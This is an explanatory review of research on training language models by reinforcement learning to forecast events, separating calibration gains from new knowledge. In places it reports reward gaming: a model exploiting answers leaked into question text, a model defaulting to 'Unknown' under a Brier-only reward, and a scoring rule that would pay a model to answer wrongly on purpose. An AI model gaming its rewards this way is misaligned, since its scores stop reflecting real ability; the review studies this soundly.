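Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Mantic's research agents gathered material on each question beforehand, and the model read the same summary at every attempt. The reward was the Brier score. Mantic also tried the logarithmic score, but training was less stable, perhaps because a single confident mistake can bring a very large penalty.

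As in the tournament system, the model weighs several scenarios. It does so by filling in a mixture model, in which each scenario has a weight *w* and a curve *F* giving the chance that the event has happened by a given date. The forecast for a deadline *T* is

*w*₁*F*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*T*) + …

Suppose a model gives 30% weight to a scenario in which the average wait for a strike is 30 days, and 70% to one in which it is 1,000 days. If the daily chance of a strike is constant within each scenario, the forecast is 21% for a 30-day deadline and 35% for a 90-day deadline. The tool therefore makes the model account for timing, which people and language models easily neglect.

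Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using the site's baseline score. This is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the true outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0, and giving every true outcome 100% scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3.

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading general models in the test. The geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Its lead over the constant forecast grew by 44%.

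The tournament falls in the middle of the training period, which weakens the test. The model never trained on the test questions, but it did train on outcomes from later in 2025, some of which may have revealed answers.

### Better evidence and different errors

Without the prepared research and the mixture tool, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the score that the untrained model got when it had both.

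The larger gain with research suggests that the model mostly learned to use evidence and fill in the scenarios well. If training had mainly taught it how politics and economies work, that knowledge should also help when it has no documents, where its weaker starting score left more room to improve. A defender of the learning view could answer that causal knowledge is of little use without current facts.

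Mantic removed the research and the tool together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. A better test would compare the model trained with research to its base model, without giving either model any research on the test questions. Any general knowledge acquired in training should still improve the trained model's predictions.

The trained model also made different errors from other models. Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a range of models, and found that it contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining forecasts with different errors helps because the errors partly cancel. If two equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 5%. If the correlation is 0.5, the reduction is 25%.

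Models can make different errors because they weigh the same evidence differently or have different random noise, so the trained model's distinct errors don't show that it had knowledge the others lacked. Grok 4 was even harder to replace in the combination, although Mantic knew of no forecasting training behind it. Mantic also doesn't report how different gpt-oss-120b's errors were before training. They may always have been unusual, and training may only have made the model accurate enough to be useful.

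### Separating calibration from accuracy

Mantic gives no separate figure for calibration, but two studies from the company Lightning Rod Labs do. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on computer-generated ones, together with news headlines. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from the news. Both studies tested their models only on questions from after the training period.

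They measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened. ECE also gives a rough way to separate calibration from resolution. If we shift each group of forecasts by its own average error, the Brier score falls by at least the square of the ECE. The last column of the table subtracts that amount, so its figures are upper limits on the corrected scores, and the differences between them are approximate.

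| Test questions and model | Brier score | ECE | Brier score after correction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,265 from Polymarket** | | | |
| 14-billion-parameter model, before training | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.207 |
| Same model, after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.186 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| **293 from Metaculus** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
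| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-235B, no forecasting training | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.175 |

*Future-as-Label* reports that training improved the Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27% and halved the calibration error. But the base model was so badly calibrated that it did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Correcting its probabilities alone would have achieved about 70% of the improvement. Correcting for calibration also shrinks the trained model's lead over a model seven times its size from 0.032 to about 0.007.

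Calibration seems to explain much less of the gain in the Polymarket study, where correcting the untrained model's probabilities would have achieved only about 0.008 of the 0.025 improvement. Combining seven forecasts also helped, but a single model trained on just the 10,000 Polymarket questions already scored 0.199. So this training probably improved resolution, although the trained model still scored far worse than the market's prices, which scored 0.151.

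Training improved human forecasters mostly by reducing noise, and the seven-forecast control helps check whether the same is true of the model. For Qwen3-32B, taking the median improved the Brier score by only 0.008 on the Metaculus questions and slightly worsened it on 500 news-based ones, so random variation between attempts accounted for only a small part of its error. The median can't remove a mistake the model makes every time, such as overreacting to dramatic headlines, but training may have corrected some of these mistakes.

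A model can also improve by learning how often the answer is "yes". *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training AI agents to predict whether they would succeed at simulated household tasks. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the true success rate of about 6% per step. That shift alone produced much of the gain in Brier score, though the agents also became better at telling successes from failures.

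The most direct evidence on whether such gains carry over to new subjects comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. The hypotheses covered drug effects (such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain cell line), the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic links to human traits.

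Discrimination here means how often a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 75% and 74% of the time, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that answering 50% every time would have scored about as well. The best of the trained versions reached 82%. Rescaling the probabilities gave nearly the same calibration as training but couldn't improve discrimination, so better calibration doesn't explain all of the gain from training.

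When Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the model on two of the subjects and tested it on the third, it kept its calibration but lost its advantage in discrimination, as the elicitation view predicts for new subjects. Within a subject, though, the model did learn which hypotheses tend to be true, so training can add narrow knowledge. The transfer test used a version trained with ordinary supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, and the three subjects, all areas of biology, may have less in common than elections in different countries.

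Researchers could settle the calibration question for political events with fairly few resources. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparisons between forecasting training and a separate calibration step, using the same data, model and amount of computing. Neither Mantic nor the Lightning Rod studies made that comparison.

### What a noisy outcome can teach

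A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a forecast was good. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model tries forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. The overconfident forecast of 0.9 earns the better reward 70% of the time, whenever the event happens. Its Brier score is worse by 0.04 on average, but the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 such questions.

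Training therefore corrects a habit that affects thousands of questions, such as exaggerating, much more easily than a false belief about one country's parliament, which might affect three questions.

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise with school maths problems. Levy chose problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated the answers as percentages. In one version, a small model's reward depended on how close it came to the correct answer. In another, Levy randomly replaced each correct answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. A third version rewarded only the right format.

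After 512 examples, the model trained with clean rewards was correct about 75% of the time. With coin flips, accuracy was about 65%, no better than the roughly 68% reached when the reward contained no information about the answers. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

Because outcomes are much more random than Polymarket prices, Levy rewarded models for matching the prices. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all improved enough to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting them. The three models finished at about the same level as one another, although the smallest had started far behind. If knowledge of the world had limited them, the largest model should have finished ahead. Levy concluded that the limit came from the short news summaries in the prompt. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small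 trained models did.

The trained models also depended heavily on the content of the summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down before a deadline. A trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market probability was 0.6%.

The thesis probably understates how well training on outcomes works. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using a reward-normalisation method that harms calibration, and says this weakens the results on outcomes. ivy0's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, reports successful training on outcomes once the model could search for its own evidence. It also argues that noise is no more of an obstacle here than in pretraining, where the next word may be a typo. Mantic and Turtel et al. also trained successfully on real outcomes, using many more questions than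 Levy's 512.

The follow-up says a model trained on forecasting has a better long-term world model "as a result", but doesn't test this. It also reports some evidence against this, since training on busy markets transferred poorly to other questions. ivy0 suspects the model had learned to find somebody else's good forecast online.

### A few thousand bits

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit, so 10,000 of them carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. The true figure is lower because the model can already guess many of the answers. The untrained model's score of 38.6 on Mantic's baseline scale means that each outcome gave it an average of 1 − 0.386, or 0.61 bits, of information, so 10,000 similar questions would carry about 6,100 bits. Eight attempts at each question don't raise the total, because a single outcome determines all eight rewards.

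The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. Forecasting training is therefore very unlikely to teach a model politics or economics from scratch.

The limit applies only to what the model can learn from the outcomes themselves. The model also trains on its own reasoning, which repeats facts from the research summaries, so it might learn some of the news that way. But it would mostly learn facts about 2024 and 2025, not general knowledge of how such events come about.

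The usual reply is that a small signal can have a large effect if it changes which existing knowledge the model uses. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) argues that most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any given task, whereas every bit of reward concerns that task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 parameters, totalling 26 bytes, in a model with about 7.6 billion. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Because 26 bytes is too small to hold the rules of arithmetic, the model must already have been able to do the sums. Adjusting the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised accuracy only to 83%.

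This reply answers the objection that forecasting training can't achieve much, but only by adopting the elicitation view. Defenders of the learning view can give a better answer. A model's training text includes work by analysts who think sanctions bring down governments and by others who think they rarely do. Choosing between the two theories takes very little information, and a model that comes to rely on the right one has a better causal model than before, even though it had already read both. Because outcomes are so noisy, though, a theory would have to affect the answers to dozens of questions before training could reliably favour it. A broad rule about sanctions might affect that many, but a theory of how a single ministry works wouldn't.

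Repeating the experiment with forecasts would help show what Mantic's model learned. If training only 13 parameters could produce most of its 7-point gain, the model almost certainly learned how to use knowledge it already had and little else.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have argued over the same issue in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Their main test is pass@*k*, in which a model makes *k* attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

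Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed | Base model, average over A and B | Trained model, average over A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model looks more than four times as good on a single attempt. But the base model solves both problems if given enough attempts, so training made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new.

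Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models and in maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of hard maths problems, the trained models solved almost no problems that the base models could not. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could easily have written them.

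Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the test is biased against training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts. If that reflects its true success rate, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is already nearly 100%. Further training on the problem can't improve that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries on other problems.

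They also found that during training the model began to solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, its pass rate at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in practice. It is weaker evidence of a new ability, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 more than three-quarters of the time.

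Other work suggests that the answer depends on what the model learned earlier. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether models could learn to chain algebra steps they had already mastered, and found that reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier training had included some chains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead concludes that models can build new combinations from simple skills. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved results whether the model had one attempt or 32, provided it hadn't first studied worked solutions to the same questions.

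*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It shows that reinforcement learning usually leaves a model's internal representations close to those of its base model, so the model mainly improves on problems it already handles well. Training on hard problems can change the representations more, but long training on them makes the model forget easier ones. In unfamiliar areas the model has less to forget, so the gains are easier to see. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changes a model's answers without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

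Politics and economics are about as familiar as any subject in a pretraining corpus, which suggests that forecasting training will mostly sharpen what the model has already learned. In mathematics, developers can counter this by training only on problems the model fails, which is safe because the answers are certain. They can't easily do the same with forecasting, because a model trained only on forecasts that went wrong would learn to expect surprises too often.

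### A fair test for forecasts

Pass@*k* doesn't work for probabilities. If a model makes enough attempts, one will probably be close to 0% and another close to 100%, so one of them will score well whatever happens. A random number generator would pass too. The outcome also doesn't identify the best attempt. If the true chance was 30% and the event happened, a forecast of 60% scores better than the correct forecast of 30%.

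A fair comparison would have to combine each model's forecasts without looking at the outcome. Researchers could give both models the same articles, take the median of *k* forecasts from each, and rescale those medians with a curve fitted to earlier questions. If the base model caught up as *k* grew, training would have improved only consistency and calibration. Any remaining gap in resolution would mean the trained model used the evidence better or knew more.

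*Future-as-Label* comes closest to this with its median of seven forecasts. After the rough calibration correction, the base model's median scores about 0.187 on the Metaculus questions, compared with 0.168 for the trained model, so a gap seems to remain.

Even the median might underestimate the base model, because a good argument that appears in only one of fifty attempts barely affects it. Pass@*k* would count that attempt as a success. To account for such arguments, researchers could train a separate program on the same 10,000 outcomes to judge which of the base model's arguments to trust. If the base model combined with this program forecast as well as the trained model, training would have taught the model to choose among arguments it could already produce.

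## OpenForecaster: what else changes when a model is trained on news questions

OpenForecaster has to come up with its own answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, rather than choose between yes and no. It then states how likely that answer is to be right. Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on science and trivia questions unrelated to the future, which might reveal any general knowledge it had gained.

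### From articles to questions

The researchers started with 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three-quarters of them. A language model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote three questions from each article, all with short answers stated in the text. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected about 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then kept the best remaining question from each article.

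That left about 157,000 questions, but in over 40% the background information or resolution rules revealed the answer. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote those passages, and the researchers used a text search to remove any question that still contained its answer. They also dropped questions that had numerical answers or were about events before 2024. The final dataset, OpenForesight, has 52,183 questions. The answer is a name in nearly half of them and a place in a fifth.

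They used it to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that could already reason at length before answering. Each training question came with a random number of news passages, from none to five, so that the model would learn to answer with little evidence. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the true one, since a correct answer can take more than one form, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton".

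### The reward

The reward is the Brier term plus one point if the answer is right. With *q* as the model's confidence in its answer, the Brier term is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.3, a right answer therefore scores 1 + 0.51 = 1.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09.

The model can improve its Brier term without finding the right answer. One question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model chose South Korea with 85% confidence, which gave a Brier term of −0.72. It was still wrong after 400 and 800 training steps, but its confidence fell to 60% and then 30%, which raised the Brier term to −0.09.

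When the reward was the Brier term alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the point for accuracy cut that share to about 4%. A model's accuracy therefore depends partly on how often it guesses instead of answering "Unknown". Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time.

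### Questions from unseen news sources

The main test had 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. The questions came from Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which had supplied training articles. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly, which was more than Qwen3-235B but slightly less than the other large models. Its Brier score was better than that of gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size.

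The researchers also tested the models on 86 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark. OpenForecaster was the most accurate model by a wide margin and had close to the best Brier score. With so few questions, though, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about five percentage points.

These comparisons with other models don't show how much the training itself helped. A breakdown of 207 questions from The Guardian, another outlet absent from the training data, compares the same model before and after training. Accuracy is the average over three attempts.

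| Section of The Guardian | Questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 20 | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Australian news | 15 | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| US news | 21 | 41.3% | 44.4% |
| Football | 30 | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| Other sport | 37 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| All questions, including other sections | 207 | 36% | 43% |

The separate rows are noisy, since the improvement in world news amounts to about two more correct answers out of 20. The researchers also used these questions to choose their training method, which may slightly inflate the overall gain. Even so, the model named the right answer more often than before with the same kind of evidence, and better calibration can't explain that.

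Some of the new correct answers required little insight into how events unfold. One question asked which former governor of the Bank of England a Guardian article would name in criticising "moral hazards" during the 2007–08 financial crisis. Before training, the model named Andrew Bailey, the governor in 2025. After training, it named Mervyn King, the governor during the crisis.

Another question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors. The retrieved articles described an earlier demand from Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, and the untrained model named her with 95% confidence. The trained model correctly answered Marco Rubio, citing the reference to the secretary of state in the question's background. Its response also included the false claim that Rubio had held the post in 2024.

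The model may have learned about Rubio's appointment during training. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, Qwen3 usually gives October 2023 or June 2024, both before he took office. Forecasting training could therefore raise accuracy by teaching a model who holds which job, without improving its causal understanding. But Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on the questions in chronological order and in random order. If recent facts had accounted for much of the gain, ending training on the latest news should have helped.

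The trained model's mistakes suggest that it often lacked evidence or failed to use what it knew. Most commonly, the retrieved articles lacked the necessary information. In one case, the model had to predict when New York would certify the results of a primary held on 24 June. It reasoned that certification usually takes two to six weeks, but guessed 15 August, more than seven weeks after the primary. The correct date, 15 July, was within the range it had given.

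### How much of the gain is calibration?

A smaller experiment lets us estimate this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions from Forbes and tested it on the Guardian questions. Its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better on this version of the scale). Accuracy was lower than in the table above, probably because the model had no retrieved articles.

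If the untrained model had given the same answers but stated 19.3% confidence every time, its score would have been 0.193², or 0.037. That change alone would have produced 0.046 of the 0.095 improvement, or just under half. Raising both the accuracy and the constant confidence to 22.4% would add another 0.013, or about 14% of the improvement.

The remaining 0.036 came from the model giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. The untrained model may already have had some of this ability, hidden by its overconfidence. If so, calibration explains even more of the gain. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from more accurate probabilities rather than more correct answers.

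*Do Your Own Research* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained to search for its own evidence improved most reliably in calibration and in how often it submitted a forecast.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028, without retrieved articles. Nobody knew the outcomes, so the researchers checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities that a law will pass and that it won't should add up to 100%.

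Training reduced the arbitrage measure, which is the profit a trader could make from contradictory probabilities, by 44%. It reduced a second, statistical measure by 19%. The developers' blog post, *OpenForecaster*, gives smaller reductions of 15% and 4%, and in those results the model became worse at making the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these results differ.

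Consistency also requires little knowledge of the world. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. In the paper's results, the arbitrage measure fell by an average of 57% on those seven checks and 28% on the other three. More cautious probabilities may explain part of this.

The two checks that improved least concern conditional forecasts. One tests whether the probability that both A and B happen equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Violations of this rule fell by 23% on the arbitrage measure and only 3% on the statistical one. A model that had learned much more about how events depend on one another should have improved more on this check, although even perfectly consistent probabilities can be wrong.

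### Two limits on what the model learned

If forecasting training teaches a model how the world works, that knowledge should help it answer any question about the same events, however phrased. Chandak and colleagues compared three training sets of 20,000 questions each. The yes-or-no questions came from the prediction market Manifold.

| Training questions | Brier score on open-ended questions | Performance on yes-or-no Metaculus questions |
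|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting level |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 | No improvement |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and training only on yes-or-no questions helped very little with open-ended ones. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the form of the question. The model may have gained knowledge but needed practice at turning it into a yes-or-no probability. The topics also differed, since the open-ended questions came from a business magazine and Metaculus covers a wider range of subjects. Still, knowledge of politics or economies general enough to count as a better world model should have helped at least a little.

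This is why the final training set included some Metaculus questions. On 449 later questions from the site, OpenForecaster did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick but much worse than gpt-oss-120b.

The second limit comes from the leaked answers. Training on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, attributes the damage to shortcuts. The model could earn rewards by finding the answer in the question's text, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there.

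The learning view depends on shortcuts failing over tens of thousands of varied questions, but this shortcut kept earning rewards throughout training. Filtering may leave subtler clues, because the text search catches only the exact answer and the model that wrote each question had already read what happened. For example, a question about the name a new pope would take "upon his election on May 8, 2025" reveals when the conclave would end. Good results on FutureX are useful because its questions came from a different process.

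### Calibration on tests unrelated to the future

The three unrelated tests were SimpleQA, which has questions about obscure facts; GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult graduate-level science questions; and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The model answered without retrieved documents, and its calibration improved on all three after forecasting training.

Chandak and colleagues chart the size of these changes and the model's accuracy on the tests, but in their abstract and conclusion they claim transfer only in calibration. The result therefore shows that the model's confidence matched its performance better, but not that the model knew more science or history.

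Better calibration is useful in itself. Chandak and colleagues suggest substituting "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence. In an earlier version of their work, they reported fewer hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods, on SimpleQA. But a model can hallucinate less by assigning low confidence to its wrong answers, even if it hasn't learned the correct ones.

### The same kind of transfer without any forecasting

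*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to state its confidence when answering questions about known facts. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the same reward as OpenForecaster but without the extra point for accuracy.

Damani and colleagues show that not every proper scoring rule works in this role. Suppose the model earns one point for a correct answer plus a logarithmic score for its confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier score, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

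They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both useful ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model therefore had to judge whether it had enough evidence, much as OpenForecaster does when it reads news passages.

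The researchers then tested it on six other sets of questions covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science. The six include SimpleQA and GPQA, so they partly overlap with OpenForecaster's tests. The table gives expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average accuracy on six other tests | Average calibration error on six other tests |
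|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained with a reward for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR roughly halved the model's calibration error on subjects absent from its training, although the model had not predicted any future events. Its average Brier score on those tests improved from 0.41 to 0.21 on the usual scale, where lower is better. A model that kept its original answers and always stated 53% confidence would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement required no new knowledge.

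The model's confidence also became a better guide to whether its answers were right. Before training, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. After RLCR, this rose to 68%. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning explicitly about uncertainty and using the same network to answer and to judge the answer both help. Accuracy on the unrelated tests also rose by about three percentage points, so a small accuracy gain for OpenForecaster on such tests would not show that it had learned from future events.

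A model can become better calibrated on a subject while becoming less accurate on it. In another experiment, they first showed the model 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty, then trained it with RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects fell significantly, possibly because it had forgotten some of what it knew, but its calibration on those subjects was the best of all the models they trained on mathematics.

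This makes elicitation the simpler explanation for OpenForecaster's transfer. Both models received a similar reward for honest confidence, and both became better calibrated on unrelated questions. OpenForecaster also started as a reasoning model, and such models tend to be overconfident when their earlier training rewarded only correct answers. Forecasting training may have corrected some of that overconfidence.

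The two studies used different starting models and amounts of data, so the comparison isn't perfect. Researchers could settle the matter by training Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA with the same reward as OpenForecaster and giving both models the same tests. If the HotpotQA model were as well calibrated on science and trivia as OpenForecaster, predicting future events would have added nothing to the transfer of calibration. Testing both models on news questions would then show whether practice with real events adds anything that practice at weighing documents does not.

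### The accuracy that calibration can't explain

Results on the forecasting questions themselves give the learning view stronger support. OpenForecaster became more accurate on questions from news outlets it had never trained on, and the method also worked for other families of models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25 percentage points in accuracy on the 302-question test and overtook Qwen3-235B, a model nearly 30 times larger.

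Most of that gain probably wasn't new knowledge of the world. Llama 3.1 8B had not been through reinforcement learning before, so it also had to learn to reason carefully about a question and its evidence, which Qwen3-8B could already do. Qwen3-8B gained only about six points on the Guardian questions after training on the same news. Chandak and colleagues attribute Llama's large gain to its poor starting performance and its surprisingly strong response to this kind of training.

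However, Llama's accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the researchers added more training questions. If the model were learning only a few habits, such as lowering its confidence or trusting the status quo, a few thousand examples should have been enough. It may have kept improving because it was picking up many narrower patterns, such as how parties choose leaders or how courts handle appeals, or because learning to weigh evidence takes many examples. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look inside the model, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does with a similar forecaster.

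Because these models are small, their results also don't rule out the learning view. A model with 8 billion parameters retains less of its pretraining text than a large one and may be less able to build a detailed causal model from thousands of outcomes. A larger model might learn more from the same questions, or it might already know most of what it could learn from them. Mantic's forecaster had about 15 times as many parameters and still improved, but its results don't show which possibility is right because they lack separate figures for calibration.

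## AlphaBet: separating better searching from better probabilities

OpenForecaster learned from passages that a retrieval program had already picked, so its training could not teach it to look for better ones. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that does its own research, then measured how much of its improvement came from finding better articles and how much from turning articles into better probabilities. The elicitation view holds that forecasting training mainly improves these two abilities, and this is the most direct measurement of them so far.

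### How the model practises

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It pairs resolved events with an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can return to any date in an event's history and see only the news published by then. It uses several forecast dates for each event, favouring days when the market price moved or there was a lot of news, and leaves out questions that the archive barely covered.

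AlphaBet is GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, further trained by reinforcement learning on 1,028 of these events. On each forecast date, the model searches the archive, reads articles, runs short programs if it needs to calculate something, and gives a probability to every possible outcome. It makes 16 separate attempts, and training favours those with better Brier scores. Each forecast date is a separate task, scored against the event's outcome, so the 1,028 events provide 3,965 tasks.

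All the training events closed before March 2026, and the 230 test events opened and closed between March and May. This is a cleaner separation of training and test data than in Mantic's experiment, where some training outcomes came after the test questions.

Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all options, so the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. The average test question has about eight options. A forecaster who gives every option equal probability scores 0.771.

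### The information gap and the reporting gap

In an invented example, a model has to forecast whether striking dockworkers will return to work by Friday. A local newspaper in the archive has reported how the union's members voted on a pay offer. The chance of a return is 80% if they voted for the offer and 40% if they voted against it. For someone who hasn't seen the report, both results are equally likely, so the best forecast is 60%. The model misses the report and forecasts 90%.

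- The **information gap** is the distance between the best possible forecast from everything in the archive (80% or 40%) and the best possible forecast from what the model found (60%).
- The **reporting gap** is the distance between the best possible forecast from what the model found (60%) and the forecast it gave (90%).

For the Brier score, each distance is the sum of the squared differences for "yes" and "no". The information gap is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and the reporting gap is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Even a perfect forecaster who had read the newspaper would have an expected score of 0.40, because the outcome is still uncertain. The model's expected score is therefore 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.66.

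Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up in this way on average for any strictly proper score, as long as no information from after the forecast date leaks in. The split resembles the one Satopää and colleagues made for human forecasters, with bias and noise both counted under reporting. But nobody knows the best possible forecast for a real question, so nobody can calculate the gaps directly. Also, rewarding the final score reduces only their total, so one gap could grow while the other shrinks.

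### The overall improvement

FutureX, the outside benchmark that Chandak and colleagues also used, provides a second test with 343 questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Untrained, with the BLF scaffold | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
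| Trained with the OpenForecaster recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, all dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought GLM-4.5-Air level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, though the market's own prices were still well ahead at 0.498.

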